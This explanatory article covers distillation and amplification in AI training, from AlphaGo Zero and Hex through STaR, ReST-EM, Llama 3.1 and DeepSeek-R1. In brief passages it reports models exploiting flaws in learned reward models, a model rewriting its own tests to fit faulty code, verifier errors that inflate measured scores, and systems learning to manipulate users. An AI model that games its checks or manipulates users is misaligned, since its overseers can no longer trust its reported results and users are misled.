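# Distillation inside frontier AI training pipelines and whether it produces the next frontier model

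## Distillation, amplification and the question about the frontier

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to compress a large model into a small one that was cheap to run, and many still do. Developers of large language models (programs that produce text one token, or word fragment, at a time) now also use it inside their own training pipelines, where the teacher is often one of the developer's earlier models and the student is a candidate for the next one.

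The material includes worked solutions that passed a check, reasoning traces (the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer), rewritten documents, and the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token. Text that a model has written or rewritten is called synthetic data. Lambert (2026) says in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, that the leading models need synthetic data to reach their best performance.

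A cheap copy of an existing model is useful, but it doesn't improve on the best available performance. Developers can also combine distillation with amplification, which is any procedure that gets better answers out of a model than one ordinary attempt would, such as search, longer reasoning, selecting from many samples, or reinforcement learning. It is an open question whether this combination can raise the absolute frontier, meaning the best performance that any existing model reaches, whatever its size and cost, or can only make existing performance cheaper and more reliable.

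### The stages of a training run

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict each token in a very large body of text, often many trillions of tokens, from the ones before it. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert shows this with the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given an opening about who was president of the United States in 2006, it names George W. Bush and then moves off topic to John McCain, an executive order and the calendar for 2009.

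An earlier model can write or rewrite some of the documents used in pretraining. It can also supply probabilities for the next token at each position in human-written documents, and the new model learns to match those probabilities. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's Gemma and Gemini among the model families that gained from this matching, and cites one study that found the opposite.

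The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains the model to reproduce example responses. Earlier models have largely replaced people as the source of these examples. People wrote most of the roughly 10,000 examples used in OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe, the standard when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the research institute Ai2, used about a million examples by Lambert's count, and most came from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. For models that reason at length, the examples include reasoning traces.

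In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, and training adjusts it towards those that score well. The score may come from a reward model, which has learned to predict human preferences, or from a verifier, which checks whether an attempt is right using an answer key, a test suite, a proof checker or a judging model. An earlier model can write the problems, pick the better of two responses, or grade a response against a list of criteria. It can also serve as a teacher after RL has finished. Several developers now train specialists, copies of a model that each go through RL in one domain, and then distil them into a single final model.

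In practice, the order is less simple. Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds of training, and the best attempts from an RL stage can become SFT examples for the next round.

### Training on text and training on probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, and credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. They worked with classifiers, networks that sort an input into one of several classes, and argued that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers are useful for training another network. A network that recognises a photograph of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratio between the two carries information about how the network generalises that the label "BMW" alone lacks. To give such small probabilities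 more influence, they divided the network's internal scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities, which flattens the distribution. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors after ordinary training, but 74 when it also learned to match the softened probabilities of a large network, which itself made 67.

For language models the idea takes two forms. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_n)$ the response, $q$ the teacher's probabilities and $p$ the student's. If the student trains on the teacher's text, the teacher writes $y$ and training lowers the loss

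$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. This is the ordinary SFT loss, with a model in place of a human author. If the student trains on the teacher's token probabilities, each position contributes a sum over the whole vocabulary $V$:

$$L_{\text{prob}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{v \in V} q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

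Both are cross-entropies, but they differ in how much information the student receives about the teacher. Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "so" 60% of the time, "therefore" 30% of the time and something else otherwise. A single written response contains only one of these continuations, while the probabilities cover them all. As Zhang (2026) observes in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, the probabilities also show how confident the teacher is and which alternatives are plausible.

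Text is easier to get than probabilities, since anyone who can read a model's answers can train on them. Probabilities require access to the teacher's raw output and, usually, a student that splits text into the same tokens. A developer that distills its own models can normally arrange both. Either the teacher or the student can write the responses used for training. In on-policy distillation, the student writes them and the teacher supplies probabilities at every step.

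### What a perfect copy cannot do

Cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(q, p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the teacher, so training the student cannot change it. The remaining term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The same holds for $L_{\text{text}}$ when averaged over many responses sampled from the teacher. The best student that either loss can produce is therefore an exact copy of the teacher, so any improvement over the teacher must come from something other than minimizing these losses.

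Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe the same puzzle in terms of information theory. The data-processing inequality seems to imply that a model cannot create new information by training on its own output. They answer that a model can contain good responses but rarely produce them. Checking a response is often easier than writing one, so a model can judge which of its responses are better and train on those, which makes what it already contained more accessible. They call this sharpening. Selecting responses with an answer key goes further, because each accepted response brings in a little information from outside the model.

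The puzzle also assumes that the student copies the teacher's ordinary distribution. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled programs from a model at an altered temperature, with the candidate tokens truncated, and trained the same model on the unfiltered results, without any verifier. Six models from three families improved on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test. Each model learned from a reshaped version of its own distribution, so the result is consistent with the argument about exact copies, but it shows that a little reshaping may be enough to produce a gain.

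### Sixteen attempts at one problem

Selection is the more common way to change what the student copies. Take a model that gets a particular problem right 20% of the time. Its pass@1, the chance that one attempt is right, is 0.2. If the attempts are independent, sixteen of them all fail with probability $0.8^{16}$, or about 0.03, so its pass@16, the chance that at least one of sixteen is right, is

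$$1 - 0.8^{16} \approx 0.97.$$

On average, about three of the sixteen will be right. A verifier picks them out, and the developer trains the student only on those, a method called rejection sampling. In Lambert's account, engineers choose a set of prompts, draw perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each, score them all, and fine-tune the starting model on the best. Without the fine-tuning, the method is best-of-N sampling, which gives the user a better answer but doesn't change the model.

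The loss is still cross-entropy, but the student now learns to match a different distribution. Among accepted responses, every wrong one has probability zero and every right one has five times its former probability. A perfect copy of that distribution would solve the problem on every try. The student can therefore come close to doing in one attempt what took its teacher many, provided that the verifier rarely accepts wrong answers. The gains reported in *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) depended on this condition. The model can even be its own verifier. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3 models improved at mathematics, science and coding after training on solutions that they had sampled and checked themselves, with no answer key or outside teacher.

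The method is useful only if training on thousands of accepted solutions helps the student solve new problems, rather than just memorise old answers. Average scores can also mislead here, because a model that scores 20% on a test may solve a fifth of the problems every time and the rest never. Its pass@16 would then also be 20%, and selecting among its answers would not help.

A student also cannot always learn to do what its teacher achieves with help. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments on nested parentheses and the puzzle game Sokoban, using two-layer networks of about 0.68 million parameters. The teachers were networks attached to a search procedure. Students the same size as the network inside the teacher could not recover the gains from search, even when they started from that network's weights. These networks are much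 smaller than commercial language models, but the limit is one of principle, because a network of a given size may be unable to compress the computation done by some searches into a single pass.

As the pass rate falls, selection takes more attempts. At 1% per attempt, pass@16 is 15%, and it takes around 355 attempts to get back to 97%. At 0%, no number of attempts helps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of RL training, describes a run on a task the base model could not solve, in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The method learned from differences in reward between attempts in a group, so it learned nothing when every attempt failed.

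Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, reproduced the stall on a graph-search task. Denser rewards, incentives for variety and finer credit assignment all failed to end it, but mixing easier problems into the training set worked, with no change to the algorithm. *TREK* (2026) instead imports verified solutions from a stronger model, or from the same model with extra context in its prompt, until the student can reach such solutions unaided. Both remedies add training data that repeated sampling on the hard problem did not supply.

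### Three comparisons

To call a student "better than its teacher" can mean several things, and they need separate names.

- The teacher comparison sets the student against its teacher, each answering once.
- The best-system comparison sets the new model against the best system that the developer already had, including whatever search, repeated sampling or checking that system used.
- The equal-budget comparison sets the new model against what the same computing budget would have bought without inherited data.

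The comparison with the teacher is the easiest to run, but it doesn't show whether the student advances the absolute frontier. A student that solved the example problem 90% of the time would far outperform its teacher, which solves it 20% of the time. The developer could already reach 97% by giving the teacher sixteen attempts and a verifier, so the student would only reduce the compute needed for a result that was already possible.

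Hinton and colleagues found the same pattern in speech recognition. A single network classified 58.9% of short audio frames correctly, and the averaged predictions of ten such networks reached 61.1%. One network distilled from the ten, the same size as the first, reached 60.8%. It kept over 80% of the ensemble's gain but was still slightly less accurate than the ensemble.

In the best-system comparison, the old model keeps its sixteen attempts and the new model gets sixteen of its own. As an invented example, suppose the teacher solves a harder problem once in a hundred tries, and training on accepted solutions to easier problems raises the student's rate to one in ten. The student would then succeed within sixteen attempts 81% of the time, against the teacher's 15%. This example depends on the assumption that training on easier problems improves performance on harder ones. On a strict reading,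 the frontier still has not moved, because the number of attempts does not count and the teacher could match the student with about 168. But someone would have to recognise the right attempt among the 168, and answer keys exist for training problems but often not for new ones. Without a verifier, a model that is right the first time is the better system outright.

When a new model beats the best earlier system, the cause is still uncertain, because new models tend to come with more computing power, fresh data and a better design, any of which might account for the gain. Only the equal-budget comparison isolates what the inherited data contributed. Developers have little reason to run it, because it requires a second large training run that deliberately leaves out useful data. A clean control is hard to build now that so much text on the web was written by models. It is also unclear how much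 of the computing power used to train the teacher should count toward the budget.

Busbridge and colleagues come closest to an answer. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, measured how well each model predicted ordinary English web text, and counted compute in several ways. When the compute budget included training the teacher and only one student was needed, ordinary training always gave the better model. When the teacher already existed, or would serve many students, distillation won up to a compute level that grew with the student's size, after which ordinary training caught up. A developer that can use last year's model as a teacher is in this second, more favourable position. The teachers in these experiments supplied plain next-token probabilities, with no search, selection or reinforcement learning behind them, so the results only show what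 a student gains by copying a teacher's predictions.

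## Expert iteration from AlphaGo Zero to Llama 3.1

The clearest success of combining amplification with distillation came in the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Its networks had first learned from games between people. DeepMind (2017) announced a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that started from random play and learned only from games against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

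AlphaGo Zero's training method is now called expert iteration. The developer amplifies a model, trains it to reproduce the amplified results, and repeats the process with the improved model.

### One round of AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program built around one neural network. The network takes a board position $s$ and returns a probability $p_a$ for each possible move $a$, along with a value $v$, which estimates whether the player to move will win. It can play on its own by always choosing its most probable move, but it plays much better with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores the positions that could follow. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 search simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

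A simulation starts from the current position and works down a tree of possible continuations. At each position it takes the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Here $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of earlier simulations that tried it, $Q$ is the average value of the positions they reached, and $c$ is a constant. At first the search mostly tries moves that the network rates as probable. As $N$ grows, the second term shrinks and the choice depends more on $Q$. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and that value updates the averages for all the moves that led there. A move that the network rated at 5% can therefore overtake one rated at 60% if the positions reached through the 60% move keep receiving low values.

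After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, $\pi$. These usually pick much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities do. The program then plays a game against itself using $\pi$, and for every position it stores $\pi$ and the eventual winner $z$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ from the point of view of the player to move. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

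$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The middle term is the same cross-entropy used to train a language model on a teacher's token probabilities, except that the teacher is the network's own search. The first term trains the value estimate on actual game results, and the last discourages large weights. A network that matched $\pi$ exactly would produce in a single pass the move probabilities that the search needed 1,600 simulations to compute. The next round of search starts from this improved network, finds better moves, and produces new training data.

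DeepMind added two safeguards. It mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search could try moves the network had rated as unlikely. It also tested each new version in 400 games against the best version so far, and used the new version to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of the test games.

### The ratings

The final version of AlphaGo Zero trained for about 40 days and played 29 million games against itself. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament that allowed five seconds per move. They rated the players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

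| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui, 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master was the strongest Go program before AlphaGo Zero. It used the same training algorithm but started from human games and hand-designed features, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 in a match with two hours per player. AlphaGo Zero therefore passes the best-system comparison, since both programs played with search and each ran on a single machine with four of Google's TPU chips.

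Without search, the network would have failed the same comparison. It was rated 2,130 Elo points below the full player, which it would almost never beat, and slightly below AlphaGo Fan, a two-year-old program that used search. Distillation carried each round's gains into the next, but the final system still needed amplification by search to play at its best.

These ratings do not settle the equal-budget comparison, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. To measure the design's effect, DeepMind trained old and new versions on the same self-play games. One change added over 600 Elo points and another added around 600 more, a large share of the 1,446 points separating AlphaGo Zero from AlphaGo Lee. In a separate test, DeepMind trained the new design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught player did and was stronger at first, but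 the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours.

### Expert iteration in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same loop at University College London and named it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They called the search the expert and the network the apprentice. They published after DeepMind had submitted its AlphaGo Zero paper but before that paper appeared. They applied the method to Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

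Their experiments used about 100,000 times less training computation than DeepMind's, by their own estimate, but separate the steps of the loop more clearly. They began with a plain tree search that used no network and ran 10,000 simulations per move. A network trained to imitate it won 87 of 162 games against it, so the copy was about as good as the original. They then used this network to guide the search, and the guided search beat the plain one in 97% of games. Running the network made the search about half as fast, so a fair comparison is a plain search with twice as many simulations, which won only 56% of games against the original plain search. For the same thinking time, the distilled network improved play much more than extra search did, although this leaves out the computation used to train it.

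As the loop continued, later apprentices playing without search comfortably beat earlier experts that combined an older version of the network with search. Within a single round, however, the expert's strength limits what the apprentice can learn by imitation, so progress depends on building a stronger expert each time.

Anthony and colleagues also compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that does not search, starting both from the same network. Expert iteration learned stronger play faster, measured by the number of network evaluations. This comparison is about as close as the early work came to an equal-budget test.

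The form of the training data also affected the apprentice's strength. One apprentice learned only which move the search had chosen, and another learned how the search had divided its simulations among all the moves. They predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. Training penalized the second apprentice less for confusing two moves of similar strength, so it could focus on the decisions that mattered. A language-model student gets a similar advantage from learning token probabilities instead of only the written text.

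The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when each used 10,000 simulations. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. A newer version was stronger but not available for testing, so Anthony and colleagues claimed only that their program was competitive with the best. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended DeepMind's own version of the loop to two more games.

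### Iterated amplification

The day after DeepMind's announcement, Paul Christiano, a researcher working on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), proposed using the loop to train AI systems safely. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* he argued that the program was a proof of concept for this approach. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that reliably captures what people care about. AlphaGo Zero's network instead learns to imitate a slower, more capable process built from itself. If such a process could make a system more capable without changing its aims, developers could repeat it many times to produce a system that was both powerful and aligned.

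Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training method called iterated amplification. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, several copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains to predict the combined answer directly. At first the model answers at random, so the person has to work without its help and can answer only simple questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones.

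Iterated amplification was meant for tasks such as economic policy or the security of a large computer network, where no one can reliably judge an attempt as a whole. The usual fallback is to reward something easy to measure, such as user satisfaction, but a system optimized for that may learn to manipulate its users. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explained that the method builds a training signal from scratch, whereas expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, reinforces one that already exists.

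The experiments used five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph, with a fixed program in place of the person. The model learned nearly as fast as one trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. The goal was to match that model with less information, so the experiments offer no evidence about reaching a new frontier. They also did not test whether a person could break down a realistic task in this way.

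### STaR and ReST-EM

To use expert iteration on language, researchers needed a substitute for tree search. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), used an answer key. Its loop needs a large set of questions with answers and about ten worked examples to show the model what reasoning should look like.

1. The current model writes a reasoning trace and an answer for each question.
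2. The answer key removes every trace that ended in a wrong answer.
3. For each question it missed, the model sees the right answer as a hint and writes a trace that leads to it. If this succeeds, the trace goes into the training data without the hint.
4. The original model, before any of this training, trains on all the accepted traces. The result becomes the current model for the next round.

Without the hints, progress stops once the model no longer solves any new problems. Restarting from the original model each time is meant to limit overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.

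Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that initially solved fewer than 1% of two-digit addition problems, even with worked examples. After 16 rounds of training, it reached 89.5% on addition of numbers with up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained to give the answer directly. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it rose from about 37% with worked examples to 72.5%, compared with 60% for direct training on the answers. The final model scored far higher than the original GPT-J, its first teacher, but a model thirty times larger had already reached 73.0%, and people score 89%.

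*EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, reports that the loop also often worsens calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) scaled the idea up at Google DeepMind in *Beyond Human Data*, using PaLM 2 models. Their method, ReST-EM, sampled many answers per question, whereas STaR took one. They dropped STaR's hints because in early tests the hints led to many more solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning.

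The name refers to expectation–maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between two steps. Let $p_t(y \mid x)$ be the current model's probability of writing solution $y$ to problem $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first step forms a target distribution,

$$q_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto r(x,y)\,p_t(y \mid x),$$

which in practice means rejection sampling. The second trains the base model to match it. Singh and colleagues show that the whole procedure is also a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates a large batch of attempts before each update, instead of updating continuously.

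On competition mathematics and programming problems, models trained this way improved more than models trained on solutions written by people. They also did better on related tests outside the training, including a Hungarian high-school mathematics exam. They still outperformed the original models when both had several attempts at each problem (pass@k). These results partly meet the best-system comparison, but only against the same developer's starting models. Singh and colleagues included GPT-4's scores to show general progress, but warned that models of such different sizes were not really comparable.

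Returns diminished after about two rounds. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting to a small set of problems, 7,500 in mathematics and 2,342 in programming. In programming, most of the gain came from the first round, and further rounds lowered scores. STaR's training on addition may have lasted longer, at 16 rounds, partly because a computer can generate unlimited sums with correct answers. Zelikman and colleagues generated 50,000 sums and drew 10,000 for each round.

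### Llama 3.1 405B

In 2024 Meta used repeated rejection sampling to train Llama 3.1 405B, then among the strongest models with openly available weights. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six rounds of training after pretraining. In each round, the best model from the previous round usually wrote the responses, and a reward model chose which to keep. Meta used the kept responses, along with other data, for supervised fine-tuning, and then trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. People provided new preference judgements in every round, which added information from outside the model. For some of the harder mathematics problems, Meta used Monte Carlo tree search, with a learned model instead of the rules of a game scoring the steps of a solution.

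The paper reports that the smaller Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, improved significantly at programming after training on data from a larger and more capable model. In Meta's initial experiments, training the 405B model on data it had generated itself did not help and could even make performance worse.

Meta solved this problem by running the code. The 405B model wrote programs for a large set of problems, and software tools checked them for syntax errors and poor style. The model also wrote tests for each program. If a program failed, Meta gave the model the error messages and had it try again, keeping only the examples that eventually passed every check. About 20% of the programs were wrong at first but corrected later. Meta repeated the process for several rounds, with each improved model generating data for the next.

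This fits the argument that copying needs some other source of improvement, but the evidence is weak. Meta published no scores for the failed experiments or for a matched run with execution feedback, and the finding applies only to programming data. Execution feedback was also an imperfect check, because after a failure the model could change its tests to fit the program instead of fixing the program.

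### What games provide that text does not

Go has exact rules, so a search can work out what position follows from any sequence of moves. A finished game has a definite winner, and DeepMind chose a scoring system that could settle positions where human conventions are ambiguous. A commenter on Christiano's 2017 post, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, argued that the loop works because someone eventually wins, which stops the network's predictions from drifting away from reality. Another participant added that even a game of random moves has a winner, and that iterated amplification has no equivalent.

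Self-play helps to explain how AlphaGo Zero could start from nothing. One side always wins, so the program can learn from its games however weak both sides are. The opponent improves as the player does, which keeps the games suitably difficult. Self-play also keeps producing new positions. AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 new games in each round, while ReST-EM reused the same few thousand problems.

Text has few of these advantages. Proof checkers and good test suites come close for some tasks, but no rule determines whether an essay, a research plan or a diagnosis is right. One contributor to the discussion of *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, a forum post written after OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model in 2024, expected that larger models would be able to evaluate outcomes they could not yet achieve, and that developers could train on those judgements. How well this would work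 depends on how often the models judge wrongly.

### The effect of a noisy verifier

Suppose a model is right with probability $p$, and a verifier accepts every right answer but also a fraction $f$ of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}.$$

With $f = 5\%$, a thousand attempts at problems of varying difficulty would give the following results.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
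|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 95% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 83% |
| 5% | 50 | 47.5 | 51% |
| 1% | 10 | 49.5 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 50 | 2% |

The same verifier produces a fairly clean training set for problems the model solves one time in five, and a mostly wrong one for problems it solves one time in a hundred. For 90% of accepted answers to be right, the verifier could accept nearly 3% of wrong answers in the first case, but only about 0.1% in the second. The loop is therefore weakest on the hardest problems, which a model would need to solve to advance the absolute frontier.

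Further rounds may or may not fix this. If the student copies the accepted answers perfectly, its success rate on the 1% problem rises to 17% after one round. If the verifier's mistakes are random, so that a wrong answer accepted once would probably be rejected the next time, a second round raises the rate to 80% and a third to 99%.

But many verifier mistakes are consistent. An answer key always accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and a model that misreads a programming problem may write tests with the same misreading. Suppose the same 5% of wrong answers pass every time. After one round, the student produces only right answers and wrong answers that pass, so the verifier accepts all of them. Later rounds train the student on its own unfiltered output, and its accuracy stays at 17% while its measured score is 100%.

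## DeepSeek-R1 and the traces of R1-Zero

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, kept verifier mistakes low by choosing problems whose answers a computer could check. In January 2025 it released two reasoning models with open weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without example solutions. DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for ordinary users, learned partly from text that R1-Zero had written.

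*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang and colleagues, describes how DeepSeek built both models and gives scores after every stage of training. They later revised the paper for the journal Nature and added a long supplement. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that by submitting to peer review, "DeepSeek basically showed its hand".

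DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the base model has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

### Learning from groups of attempts

DeepSeek prompted R1-Zero to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, without advice on how to reason. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and two rules scored them. The accuracy rule compared the final answer with an answer key, or ran a program against tests. The format rule checked the tags.

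The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If a group of $G$ attempts earns rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

Ignoring the format reward, suppose three of the sixteen attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.39. Each right attempt has an advantage of $0.8125 / 0.39 \approx 2.08$, and each wrong one has $-0.1875 / 0.39 \approx -0.48$. Training makes the three right attempts more probable and the thirteen wrong ones less probable.

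| Right attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 3 | +2.08 | −0.48 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success counts for much more than a routine one. If all sixteen attempts are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

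GRPO then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. Clipping limits how much the objective can gain from changing this ratio in one update. The last term penalizes distance from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek kept this penalty small, with $\beta = 0.001$, and replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point over a full run.

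The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network of about the same size to predict how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. That prediction is hard for long reasoning, because the model may later retract what it has written. When Guo and colleagues tested both algorithms on the MATH benchmark, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO, so GRPO's main advantage was that it needed less computing power. GRPO also uses the thirteen wrong attempts to update the model, while rejection sampling discards them.

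DeepSeek had seen models exploit flaws in learned reward models during long training runs, so it did not use them for reasoning problems. This limited which problems it could train on. The supplement lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, but no mathematical proofs, which are difficult to check automatically.

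The list contains far fewer questions than the account of the run implies. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each, making about 5.3 million attempts in total. Guo and colleagues call this 1.6 passes through the data, which implies around 208,000 questions. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* faulted the Nature article for disclosing too little about its training data.

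### What R1-Zero achieved

The main test during training was AIME 2024, a math competition for American high-school students. R1-Zero's accuracy with one attempt per problem (pass@1) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model built from the same base, had a pass@1 of 39.2%.

The largest gains came on hard problems. On MATH, accuracy on the hardest of five difficulty levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while the easiest levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

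R1-Zero's responses grew much longer as it trained. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped, so part of the improvement came from using more computation per answer. The model also began to check and revise its work. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" became five to seven times as common, and "wait", almost absent early in training, appeared often after step 8,000. Researchers dispute whether RL creates such abilities or only makes existing ones more frequent.

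DeepSeek had also tried something closer to AlphaGo Zero's method. It split answers into parts, used Monte Carlo tree search to look for good continuations, trained the model on the results and repeated the process. Text offers far more possible continuations at each step than a board game offers moves, so DeepSeek limited how far each branch could grow, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on a second model to judge unfinished answers, and that model was hard to train. Search helped when the model was answering questions, but repeated training on the search results did not keep improving the model. Guo and colleagues give no scores for these attempts and caution that the failure does not prove the approach unworkable.

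R1-Zero carries out part of a search within a single written response, as it tries an approach, detects an error and goes back. AlphaGo Zero's network had to compress a whole search into one pass, but a student distilled from R1-Zero's traces can learn to write out the exploration, and it uses the same kind of computation when it answers.

### Turning the traces into examples

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within one trace, and it often ended in an answer with no explanation. The model had also trained almost entirely on problems with checkable answers, and DeepSeek wanted one that could chat, write and follow instructions as well.

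R1's training therefore began with cold-start data, a small set of examples used to teach a model how to respond before RL begins. For the mathematical examples, DeepSeek gathered several thousand varied problems and had R1-Zero write multiple traces for each at temperature 1.0. It kept the traces with correct answers, using a program to recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, and applied other rules to remove traces that were repetitive or mixed languages.

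DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote the surviving traces, translating the reasoning into the language of the question, tidying the formatting and adding a readable solution at the end. It was instructed to follow the trace when writing that solution, not to solve the problem again. People had already rewritten some traces in a conversational style as examples for this step, and they also checked the output.

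The programming part used 7,655 problems from the competition sites Codeforces and AtCoder. The sites' own test cases were not public, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate new ones. DeepSeek discarded tests that failed known correct solutions, then selected from the rest those that failed known incorrect solutions. People had submitted these solutions to the competitions, so the verifier had a check from outside the model.

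DeepSeek rewrote the traces partly for commercial reasons. Guo and colleagues thought users would prefer reasoning in the first person, so R1 often uses "I", where R1-Zero used "we" or avoided pronouns. They warn that this style reflects DeepSeek's design choices and may lead users to trust the model more than they should. They also acknowledge that R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential that human habits of thought would limit.

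*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the model, noted that the exact composition of the cold-start data was unknown. The revised DeepSeek-R1 paper explains how DeepSeek made the data, but still gives its size only as "thousands" of examples.

### The four stages of R1

R1's training had four stages, and the first three each produced an intermediate model.

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the cold-start data, which gave Dev1.
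2. It trained Dev1 with RL on reasoning problems, adding a reward for staying in the target language. This gave Dev2.
3. It sampled answers from Dev2, kept the right ones, added other material and ran a second round of fine-tuning. This gave Dev3.
4. It trained Dev3 with RL on both reasoning and general requests, which gave R1.

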